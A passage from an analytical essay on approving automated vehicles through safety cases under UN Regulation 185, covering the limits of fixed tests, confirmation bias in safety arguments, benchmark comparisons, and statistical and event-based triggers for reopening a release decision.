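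No list of fixed tests could cover the second clause. A safety case can include hazards that the regulator never listed, and it works for a car with three kinds of sensor as well as for one with only cameras. Companies also have an incentive to prepare specifically for fixed tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and reduced emissions only then. A driving system could become unusually good at a published set of scenarios even if nobody intended to cheat, because its engineers kept adjusting it until it passed.

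Arguments have a different weakness. People who set out to show that something is safe tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the fire hazard. They had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway, and had left many of the hazards they did list unresolved. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage this kind of confirmation bias, and that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. An independent assessor who looks for defeaters partly does this, but usually starts with the company's own claims and data.

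Safety cases are also hard to compare. Suppose a fleet in San Francisco has 3 injury crashes per million miles. That is 55% below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71 for human drivers there, but 60% above the corrected IIHS rate of 1.87. Both benchmarks come from serious researchers, and a rule that presumes no approach is better lets the manufacturer choose one and leaves the authority to judge it. A manufacturer could then seek approval from the authority that is easiest to satisfy, and other countries would accept it under Regulation 185.

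GlobalAutoRegs reports that a British paper on the new Regulation 185 identifies requirements that no assessment provision covers, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. Until regulators correct these mismatches, two competent authorities could examine different things. China's national rules may show whether more detail helps. Its delegate told the UN forum that they would follow the draft global text, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

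On balance, regulators are right to build approval around the safety case, because no one can test before release whether a car meets a target death rate, and no list of scenarios is ever complete. But they give companies more freedom than that reason justifies. An authority could set the human benchmark for each city and test the car in secret, regularly changed scenarios. It could also set fixed minimums for clearly definable behaviour, such as staying stopped for a school bus. Companies could still build their cars as they chose, but a car that failed would have to improve, however persuasive its safety case was. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework, not as proof that the technology works.

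### When to reopen the decision

An approval depends on claims that can stop being true. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes checking whether cars in service still meet the metrics on which the company based its approval. UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false.

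The company should choose the trigger for each indicator before release, so that a bad result can't influence the choice. Suppose its safety case predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet drives 2 million miles a month, so it expects one crash a month. Suppose also that the company reviews the release decision after any month with four or more. If the prediction is correct, chance alone will trigger a review about once every four and a half years. If the true rate is three times the prediction, each month has a 35% chance of triggering a review, so the company will take about three months on average to notice. A threshold of three crashes would detect the increase sooner but cause more unnecessary reviews.

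Close calls could give an earlier warning. Research that the European Commission presented in October 2026 tested two indicators on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUROC of 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These are good scores, but they come from human drivers, and an automated car that fails to detect a cyclist won't record that the gap between them is shrinking.

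Some events should reopen the release decision even without statistical evidence. In November 2026, three Waymos entered a freeway closure. This didn't change the crash rate, but it contradicted the claim that the cars now recognised such closures, which the case for driving on freeways had depended on since June. An investigation should also reopen the decision if it finds that a simulator was wrong, that two supposedly independent sensors failed together, or that cars were driving outside their ODD without detecting it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance on the UN rules will include examples and measures for that last case.

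The company also has to update the safety case for planned changes, such as new software, a new city, the first winter, a different camera supplier, or fewer remote workers for each car. It has to identify which claims each change affects and renew the evidence for them. A Dutch proposal to the UN would regulate AI through a company's management processes, partly so that authorities would not have to approve every model update again. The company's own process would then have to be strict enough to stop a bad update.

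Changes in the human benchmark can also matter. The US traffic death rate fell by about 8% between 2024 and 2025, so a fleet that was 5% safer than human drivers when it was approved in 2024 would have been slightly more dangerous than them in 2025.

A company can sometimes reopen the decision without stopping the service. If the failed claim concerns freeways, the company can keep its cars off them while the rest of the case still holds, as happened in California. But almost every other claim depends on the system that detects pedestrians, so if the failed claim concerns that system, the cars should stop carrying passengers until the company knows what went wrong.
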